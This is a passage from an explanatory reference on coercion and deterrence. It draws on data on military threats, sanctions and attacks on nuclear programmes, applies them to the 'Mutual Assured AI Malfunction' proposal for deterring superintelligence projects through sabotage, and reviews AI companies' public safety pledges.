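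Exercises with more realistic roles provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. In the strategy game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies that can negotiate, compete and make agreements over several simulated years. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2025 on 43 of these games, in which players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. The report is based on the organizers' observations, and they did not run matched games with and without a means of enforcement, so it can't show how much enforcement would have helped.

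## The historical record of threats, sanctions and attacks on weapons programmes

Governments have threatened each other over far higher stakes than any experiment can offer, and researchers have counted how often the targets gave in. The closest historical parallel to stopping an AI developer is the effort to stop states from building nuclear weapons.

### Counting military threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded a material change from another state, such as giving up territory or admitting inspectors, and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats between states already at war. Sechser counted a threat as successful if the target complied in full, which happened in 87 episodes (41%). He recorded the use of force separately, so the successes can include targets that gave in only after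 an attack.

| Challenger | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilized or displayed its forces | 162 | 50% |
| Did neither | 48 | 12.5% |
| Was a democracy | 65 | 40% |
| Was not a democracy | 145 | 42% |

Stronger challengers did worse. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that this is because a target that gives in looks weak and invites further demands. Suppose a target would lose 4 by meeting a demand and 5 in the attack that would follow a refusal, so it gives in. If it also expects a second demand that would lose it another 2, it would lose 6 by giving in, so it refuses. The challenger could still get its way by offering 1.5 in compensation or by asking for less, but only if it knows about the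 further loss the target expects. Sechser argues that strong challengers are worse at judging that loss.

Strong states may also ask for more, while weak states may threaten only when they expect to succeed. Sechser acknowledges that his figures are simple comparisons that do not control for these differences.

Sechser's data also bear on whether leaders should tie their hands or sink costs. Threats by democracies worked no better than others, although they should succeed more often if audience costs make threats more believable. Threats backed by troop movements worked four times as often as those without. Sechser thinks this casts doubt on Fearon's conclusion that tying hands is the better signal. However, a government probably moves troops when it cares most about the outcome, and moving them also improves its chances in a war, so the signal may not explain all of the difference.

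### Threats that leave no trace

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known count of economic sanctions, and its 1990 edition classed 40 of 115 cases as successes. Robert Pape re-examined the 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He thought military force had settled 18 of the others, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded. The success rate is about 35% or about 4%, depending largely on how much credit sanctions deserve when someone also used force.

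Both counts deal mainly with sanctions that governments imposed, so they can miss successes in which the target gave in to the threat alone. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev, therefore records threats as well. But it still leaves out governments that foresee a threat and avoid doing what would provoke it.

The omission can be large. Suppose 20 governments would each start a nuclear weapons programme if nobody objected, and a powerful state credibly threatens to sanction any that do. Fifteen of them depend on trade with that state and would lose more from sanctions than they would gain from the weapons.

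| Governments | Never start | Start, then give up under sanctions | Start and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dependent on the sender | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 not dependent | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A researcher counting sanctions would find one success in five cases, or 20%, although the policy stopped 16 of 20 programmes, or 80%. The gap is a selection effect, because the data include only cases in which the threat had already failed. A less believable threat could produce a better record. If ten of the dependent governments thought the sender was bluffing, started programmes and gave up once it imposed sanctions, the researcher would count 11 successes in 15 cases, or 73%, even though the same 16 governments would end up without weapons.

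However, people could use the argument to excuse any failing policy. If the 15 governments had never wanted nuclear weapons, the record would still show one success in five, and 20% would be the correct success rate. Lebow and Stein (1990) raised this objection to two prominent statistical studies of deterrence, arguing that it is hard to identify a success without knowing what the other side intended.

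Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested for the cases missing from the record, in which the threat of sanctions kept a state from starting a nuclear programme. If such threats work, then after Congress wrote sanctions against nuclear programmes into law in the late 1970s, states that depend on the United States should have been less likely to start one, and the states that did start should have been those that sanctions hurt least. His analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 supports this, finding that sanctions deterred states from starting programmes but failed to halt those already under way. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

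States that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, and so less need for nuclear weapons. They might therefore forgo these weapons without being threatened. South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because both faced serious dangers, yet held back under American pressure after starting weapons programmes. These cases also suggest that how much a target depends on the state threatening it can matter more than whether its programme has begun.

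### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have sometimes tried to destroy a programme they could not stop with threats. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Most of the others also took place during wars. By early 2012, the only two peacetime attacks had been Israel's strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

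Governments have also planned attacks that they did not carry out. The Kennedy administration considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy Chinese nuclear plants. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps compared attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000 with occasions when states seriously considered attacking. States were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or otherwise act aggressively. They were also more likely to attack if the two states had a history of violent conflict or the target had an authoritarian government. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers.

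In some of Fuhrmann's own cases, the expected costs of an attack did count against it. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta, and the United States refrained from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military costs. The statistical result describes what usually distinguishes attacks from non-attacks, so costs may still have decided a few cases. But the result gives a government little reason to assume that its ability to retaliate will protect its programme.

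Whether an attack delays a programme depends on what the attacker can find and what the target can replace. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had each concentrated its nuclear work in one place. After the 1981 raid on Osirak, France also refused further help to Iraq's nuclear programme. But in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies missed many Iraqi plants because they did not know where the plants were or that they existed.

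Destroying a reactor can also make a government more determined to build nuclear weapons. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the Osirak raid had this effect on Iraq. It warns that an attack can drive a programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security. In that case, the attack speeds up the secret programme even though it delays the visible one.

### Why targets refuse to give in

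In the basic game, a threat works if (q − q′)F exceeds 1, where F is the penalty, q is the chance of suffering it after defying, and q′ is the chance of suffering it after complying. Most research on coercion has concentrated on q and F. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) thinks this neglect of q′ helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the count.

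He calls the difficulty the "assurance dilemma". Steps that make a threat more believable can also make the target doubt that compliance will spare it. Suppose F is 4, q is 0.5 and q′ is 0.1. The left-hand side is 1.6 and the threat works. The sender then moves bombers within range. This raises q to 0.7, but it also convinces the target that an attack may come even if it complies, so q′ rises to 0.5. The left-hand side falls to 0.8, and the target defies the threat even though it finds it more believable.

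Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment after complying, and a remedy for each.

| Why the target expects punishment anyway | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sender has other demands backed by the same penalty | South Africa expected sanctions over apartheid even if it gave way on nuclear weapons | Tie each penalty to one demand |
| Someone else may impose the penalty | Iran feared an attack by Israel, which was not part of the nuclear talks | Restrain or exclude possible spoilers |
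| Complying would reveal past violations | Libya was asked to admit to a secret programme | Tell the target what one already knows |

After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, but did not disclose all of its past work. Its leaders gradually concluded that nothing they did would end the sanctions. In recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. If those were the choices, Iraq faced sanctions whether or not it cooperated, so harsher sanctions could not have given him a reason to cooperate.

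Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Pauly found that Muammar Qaddafi responded to each rise in the danger, including Saddam Hussein's capture, by asking for more assurance rather than simply giving in, though many people took Libya's decision as proof that frightening a target works. American and British officials privately showed him their intelligence on his nuclear purchases, so he knew a confession would tell them little. In 2011, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

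Pauly's evidence is unusually direct because it includes what leaders said to each other in private. But he studied only four of at least 21 occasions when states threatened sanctions or force over nuclear programmes, and his records for Libya are much thinner than those for Iraq. South Africa later dismantled its weapons because its white leaders did not want to leave them to a Black-majority government, not because of foreign assurances. His cases show that a threat can fail because its target doubts that complying will bring relief, but they don't establish how often this happens.

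A sender's treatment of one target can also affect what others expect. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) argues that Washington has punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their programmes, and that this makes its sanctions less useful. In Miller's terms, Congress solved the problem of q in the 1970s, but later presidents created one with q′.

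### Iran

Iran has faced almost every kind of pressure a government can apply. In 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back a secret weapons programme, although nobody had tried to assure it. Pauly attributes this to the severity of the threat. In the example with the bombers, raising F from 4 to 6 would lift the left-hand side from 0.8 to 1.2, enough for the target to comply despite its doubts. But Iran gave up only part of the programme, and moved the rest underground or into work it could more easily deny.

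In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections in an agreement with the United States and five other powers. Pauly finds that Iran negotiated only after the danger of an Israeli attack had passed, which suggests that fear of attack was not decisive. By then the Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. The election of new presidents in Iran and the United States and the benefits that the agreement offered Iran may also have helped.

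The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that from 2023 to 2025 Iran became less secure as its capability grew, though it may have hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. Its leaders concluded that showing off the programme might invite an attack. They tried to calm tensions abroad while quietly continuing work that would bring them closer to a weapon.

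Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. According to Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion*, the strikes came in the middle of negotiations. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so the 2025 attack fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's explanation even though it contradicts their forecast.

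They had also predicted that bombing would achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and had the experts to rebuild. That prediction is harder to check. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, while early intelligence assessments put the delay at months. An Israeli think-tank report described by The Washington Times (2025) found an "appreciable delay" but warned that Iran might speed up secret work on a weapon.

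Inspectors could have narrowed the range, but they have lost access to almost every site. The International Atomic Energy Agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, using information from June 2025. It has been unable to verify the figure since, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

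A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would take place under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). By November his inspectors had still visited only the Bushehr power station.

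Iran's stated reasons closely match Pauly's account. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was publicly threatening further attacks. Iran's deputy foreign minister refused access until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic newspaper report from November. He also suspected that the inspections were meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme could say the same things, so these statements do not prove that better assurances would bring the inspectors back. But the attacks have given Iran a stronger motive to hide its work and a plausible excuse for doing so.

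### How far AI development resembles a nuclear programme

The most advanced AI projects, like nuclear programmes, need expensive facilities and specialized equipment that few suppliers can provide. Both also have civilian and military uses, which makes intentions hard to judge. Osirak, for example, was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards when Israel bombed it. Proposals to control AI chips and to threaten sabotage against AI projects draw on these similarities.

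Miller's results suggest that threats work best before a programme starts, and the leading AI developers started long ago. A government could still deter newcomers, or forbid a step that nobody has yet taken, such as a training run above a certain size. It would also have more influence over a company on its own territory than the United States has over Iran, because the company, like Taiwan, depends on the government making the threat, in its case for permits, courts and contracts. But Sechser's and Miller's data cover only states, so they provide no success rate for threats against private firms. Unlike an unfinished bomb, AI also earns money long before it becomes dangerous, so restraint may cost a developer more.

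A trained AI model is harder to destroy than a reactor because its developer can store copies in several countries, and an attack on one data centre would leave the other copies intact. Training the next model still takes many working chips, so an attack could delay future systems without removing existing ones.

Sanctions that take years to hurt may come too late to influence AI developers. Twelve years passed between Iran's partial retreat in 2003 and the agreement of 2015, and AI developers could train many generations of models in that time. However, a delay of a few months would disappoint anyone hoping to end a nuclear programme, but it could make an AI developer lose its lead.

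Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a state has enriched it, and instruments can detect a nuclear test. Nobody can measure AGI or superintelligence in the same way, and developers disagree about what the words mean. A developer that had crossed a red line could deny it, which lowers q, and one that had not crossed it could be punished by mistake, which raises q′. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure, but a developer might reach the forbidden capability with less computing power than the limit allows.

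## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. The three called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a superpower could not launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

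### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the possibility of fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the copies would do a decade's work in a year. The first state to attempt an intelligence recursion might get superintelligence and then weapons that could, for instance, find every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile, so its rivals could no longer deter it. It might instead lose control of its AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would not wait to see which one happened.

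The next step in the argument is that such a project would be easy to disrupt because it needs enormous data centres, which rivals can find. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the site open to sabotage during construction.

Rivals would start with spying and move on, if necessary, to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A state that foresaw this escalation would not try to dominate the others.

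They also propose measures to keep the standoff stable:

| Danger | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| A state mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war | Rivals explain in advance how their responses would escalate |
| An attack kills civilians | Developers build large data centres far from cities |
| A state sabotages an ordinary commercial service | Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies |
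| One side fortifies its project and escapes the threat | Agreements not to fortify, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences |
| Terrorists or reckless governments acquire many advanced chips | Controls on who can buy the chips |

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections and, eventually, shared off-switches.

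The paper mixes a prediction with a recommendation. It describes MAIM as the superpowers' present situation, but also explains what they should do to preserve it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear which is intended. A reply posted under their article accepts that the paper could have been clearer and separates the two. The prediction is that states can watch and cripple a rival's largest projects, and will want to if they feel threatened enough. The recommendation is that states keep their own projects vulnerable as technology changes. The prediction could be true even if states don't follow the recommendation, since a state that learns how vulnerable its projects are may prefer to protect them.

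### Where the red line would be

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja give the intelligence recursion as an example of a red line, an act that would trigger sabotage. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis questions whether that line would work. Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line: a state must not be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the other side must be able to detect the crossing, and both must understand where the line is.

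AI systems are taking over research gradually, so a developer could approach full autonomy by steps too small to justify an attack, as in Schelling's salami tactics. Training a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research. Even developers cannot predict how capable a new model will be, and they often find ways to improve it after training. Rivals that waited for a recursion to begin would be responding very late, and they might not react in time if it produced a decisive advantage within days or weeks.

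Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja do agree that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

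The grid example counters the claim that deterrence always needs a precise threshold, but it does little to solve the problem of gradual progress. Everyone would notice a grid failure, but the point at which human researchers stopped mattering might pass unnoticed. An AI developer also earns money and prestige with each step towards the threshold. And the grid may have survived for reasons unrelated to the threat.

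Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a leading model. Rivals could more easily see when a state crossed such a line, but it would delay many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better inspections could allow states to agree on earlier lines. The two sides still disagree, partly about whether states can deter the last dangerous step while allowing the ones before it.

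### What rivals could see

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would often misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than comparable American models. Senior officials from two US administrations said it surprised them. Conversely, if China collected chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

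A simple calculation shows how serious the second mistake could be. Suppose one foreign project in ten is dangerous, and intelligence agencies raise an alarm about 90% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones. Of every 100 projects, they would flag 9 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones. A government that acted on every alarm would aim two thirds of its sabotage at harmless projects. If it waited for stronger evidence, false alarms might fall to 2% of harmless projects, but it might catch only half of the dangerous ones.

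False alarms also weaken the threat, because they raise q′, the chance that a project that stays behind the line suffers sabotage anyway. Arnold adds that each side would hide its work and perhaps spread false reports that it was behind. Spying could speed up the race too, since a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that their proposals include inspections. Abecassis considers this circular because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but need the inspections to know when sabotage is justified. States could avoid this problem by demanding inspections outright, since they would know if the rival refused, but he thinks they would then have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI.

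Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that MAIM also requires security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but poor enough for rival states to watch the projects and interfere. They think today's huge training runs make both fairly easy for states, but that this could change. A company that improved its security to stop thieves could unintentionally weaken deterrence between states.

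### Stopping a project or delaying it

Deterrence by denial requires that sabotage make a project fail, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would. A state could rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis adds that a developer could return to a version saved before the sabotage. He notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy games he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither.

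Denial is harder when the prize is large. Suppose a state would spend 10 units on a project. If success were worth 20, a rival could deter the state by reducing its chance of success below 50%. If success were worth 100, the rival would have to reduce that chance below 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as something close to control of the world. If they are right, denial is less likely to deter. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets other than AI, which would carry a greater risk of war.

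Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a different problem in a 2025 commentary, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. It might choose a less dangerous method than a recursion if it knew a recursion would bring the harshest response. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused inspections, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger action.

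These are reasons to think sabotage could slow a race, but if the race continues under sabotage, the threat has failed to deter it. Slowing both sides equally would also leave the leader in the lead, although it might give safety researchers and diplomats more time. A narrow red line would answer the RAND analysts better. If a state could keep its ordinary AI services by complying, and an attack would destroy those services too, it would lose more by crossing the line than by complying. This works only if rivals can tell a recursion from ordinary development, which Abecassis and Arnold doubt.

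### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Under MAIM, the saboteur acts first and the target can threaten to retaliate, whereas under MAD a state responds to a nuclear attack that has already begun. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If so, the United States could ignore China's threat of sabotage.

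Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the leading state promises massive retaliation, fortifies its projects and hides their progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements about red lines. However, it would commit one state to sabotage and the other to retaliation, and each might have to follow through, like two drivers in Chicken who both throw away their steering wheels.

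Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, which Wildeford and Delaney had listed as a weakness. A state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure. But the saboteur might still not dare to act, because the victim might guess who was responsible.

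The RAND commentary also warns that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Arnold describes how this danger could build on itself, because if each government thinks the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to the race to superintelligence, and say that MAIM would reduce them by making each side's responses predictable. A race could lead to sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But most of the measures that would make MAIM safer, such as inspections and agreements not to fortify, need the cooperation of the state under threat, so governments could adopt the threat without ever agreeing on the safeguards.

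The RAND analysts call the threat "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a state that wants total power. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a state can use coercion to defend itself. The target's response will depend less on the label than on whether it thinks restraint will keep it safe.

### Deterrence or compellence

The seven questions from the start of this reference have less definite answers for MAIM than they had for Lutnick's letter.

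| Question | Answer for MAIM |
|---|---|
| What does the sender demand? | That a rival not begin an intelligence recursion, or stop one it has begun |
| Of whom? | Rival governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, although private companies do much of the work |
| By when? | Before the project nears completion, with no fixed date |
| Under what penalty? | Loss of the project, and possibly wider hostilities |
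| What would end the pressure? | Inspections showing that the project is not dangerous, by standards that states have yet to agree |
| Did the target believe the threat? | Too early to say: in April 2025 Abecassis saw no such threats apart from export controls |
| Did conduct change? | There is no threat whose effect anyone could measure |

Once a rival begins recursive AI self-improvement, the threat changes from deterrence (keeping it from starting) to compellence (making it stop). That point may be close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) says the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. The state making the threat would then have to specify how much of this work should stop, by when, and what it would leave alone afterwards. Demands that a rival admit inspectors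 or abandon an underground site are compellence even if self-improvement has not begun.

Some forms of MAIM would be brute force rather than coercion. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable. If the rival would believe this whatever the state did, the state could not avoid sabotage by changing its behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear development.

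### When a state might attack first

Wildeford and Delaney name two conditions for a preventive attack: a state must know that a rival is about to dominate it, and it must be willing to risk war. We can put these into a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the rival will dominate it if it waits, L the loss it would then suffer, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is better than waiting if

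psL > C.

With L = 20 and C = 5, a state would attack if p exceeded 25% when the attack was certain to work, or 50% when it had only an even chance of working.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect each part of this condition to fail. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep their estimate of p low. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, so s may be low as well. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, which makes C very high. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack in support.

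They also think these reasons could stop applying. If a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, political leaders could no longer call the danger imaginary. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. An AI race would also worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the danger may come from a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, which might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt the leading programmes nor steal their models.

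Nobody can observe p directly, and it depends on what the leading state does. A state that races raises its rivals' estimate of p, which gives them a stronger motive to attack. This is part of the case against racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make in *Against racing to AGI*. They accept that racing might make sense if the rival were certain to race, but argue that the rival's choice is not certain and that a state can influence it. To do so, they recommend cooperation "and perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures". A state that used deterrence this way would have to restrain itself too. If it raced while threatening rivals that raced, they could expect it to dominate them whether or not they complied.

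### How a leader could promise restraint

The leading state may therefore need to convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence against them. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could never trust such a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider how a state might earn that trust. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had a decisive strategic advantage.

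They identify two difficulties. First, the advantage would change what the United States stood to lose. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. Second, the country's intentions could change. A president who sincerely promised restraint might be out of office by the time the promise mattered, or might change his mind after gaining great power.

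Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of costly signals to this problem. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 10 by dominating its rival and a restrained leader would gain nothing. If the rival attacks first, either leader loses 5. A public pledge with a penalty of 4 for breaking it does not help, because an aggressive leader would still gain 6. The penalty would have to be at least 10. American voters are unlikely to punish a president that severely for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit.

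Sinking costs works even less well, because an aggressive leader would pay more than a restrained one to avoid the attack. A restrained leader would pay up to 5, whereas an aggressive one would pay up to 15, because it would avoid losing 5 and could later gain 10. The rival therefore learns nothing from the payment, and once made, the payment gives an aggressive leader no reason to hold back.

A deposit that the leader forfeits if it attacks would work better, provided it was worth more than 10. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack. It might also use its new military power to recover the chips, although it would have to strike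 the host and the rival at the same time.

The leader could also try to make itself unable to dominate other countries, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack their sovereignty, or weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. A rival would have to verify that the known systems had these limits, that no secret systems existed, and that the limited systems would not help build unlimited ones. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests, so Patell and Guest treat such guarantees as speculative.

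More ordinary measures would reassure rivals less but are easier to adopt. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and narrow the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. The wording would matter, because a swift attack by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside the law. A 2014 war powers bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such an attack might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States would soon have them.

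Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain about the future. Suppose a rival assigns a 70% chance to each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use the advantage to dominate others. Multiplying these gives p = 34%, which is above the 25% at which a state confident of its attack would strike. If the measures lowered only the last estimate, to 50%, p would fall to 24.5% and the rival would do better to wait. A rival that was certain of the first two would attack unless it put the third below 25%.

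## What AI companies have pledged to each other and the public

An AI company that promises restraint has to convince others that it will keep its word even when doing so is against its interests, as does a state that promises not to exploit its lead. Companies have made such promises since 2018, mostly in documents they can rewrite themselves.

### Promises in company policies

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 expressed concern that work on AGI would end in a race without enough time for safety. OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

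A leading developer that trusted this promise would no longer have to neglect safety to stay ahead of OpenAI. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to success. It was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026, and nobody could show that this broke the promise. The clause is still part of the debate. The podcaster Liron Shapira links to it in *Special Report*, a 2026 episode on whether the leading companies would pause together.

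Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had a clearer trigger. It required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide them in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

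Anthropic's later reasoning implies that the promise was not credible, because the company would not have wanted to keep it while its rivals raced. But because the promise was public, Anthropic had to announce the change and defend it. Other developers therefore learned in February that they could no longer count on Anthropic to stop. They might never have learned this if the rule had been private.

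The new condition makes some sense under the race models, since a developer with a long lead can stop without falling behind. But if two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even though a close race is when both are most tempted to neglect safety.

Companies have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar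 clause, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

But every company can make that argument. Suppose the first reckless release creates a 10% risk of disaster and each further one adds 2 percentage points. If four other companies followed, each could truthfully say it had added little risk, though together they would raise the total to 18%. These clauses might discourage a reckless release by making it clear that rivals will catch up. However, they would do little to deter a company that expects to win before that happens.

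| Promise | Who could detect a breach? | What would a breach cost? | Who could waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and assist | Almost nobody, because OpenAI judges whether the condition holds | Criticism, if anyone could show it | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause without adequate safeguards | Mainly its own staff, and outsiders who read its safety reports | Criticism and perhaps resignations | Anthropic, which did so in 2026 |
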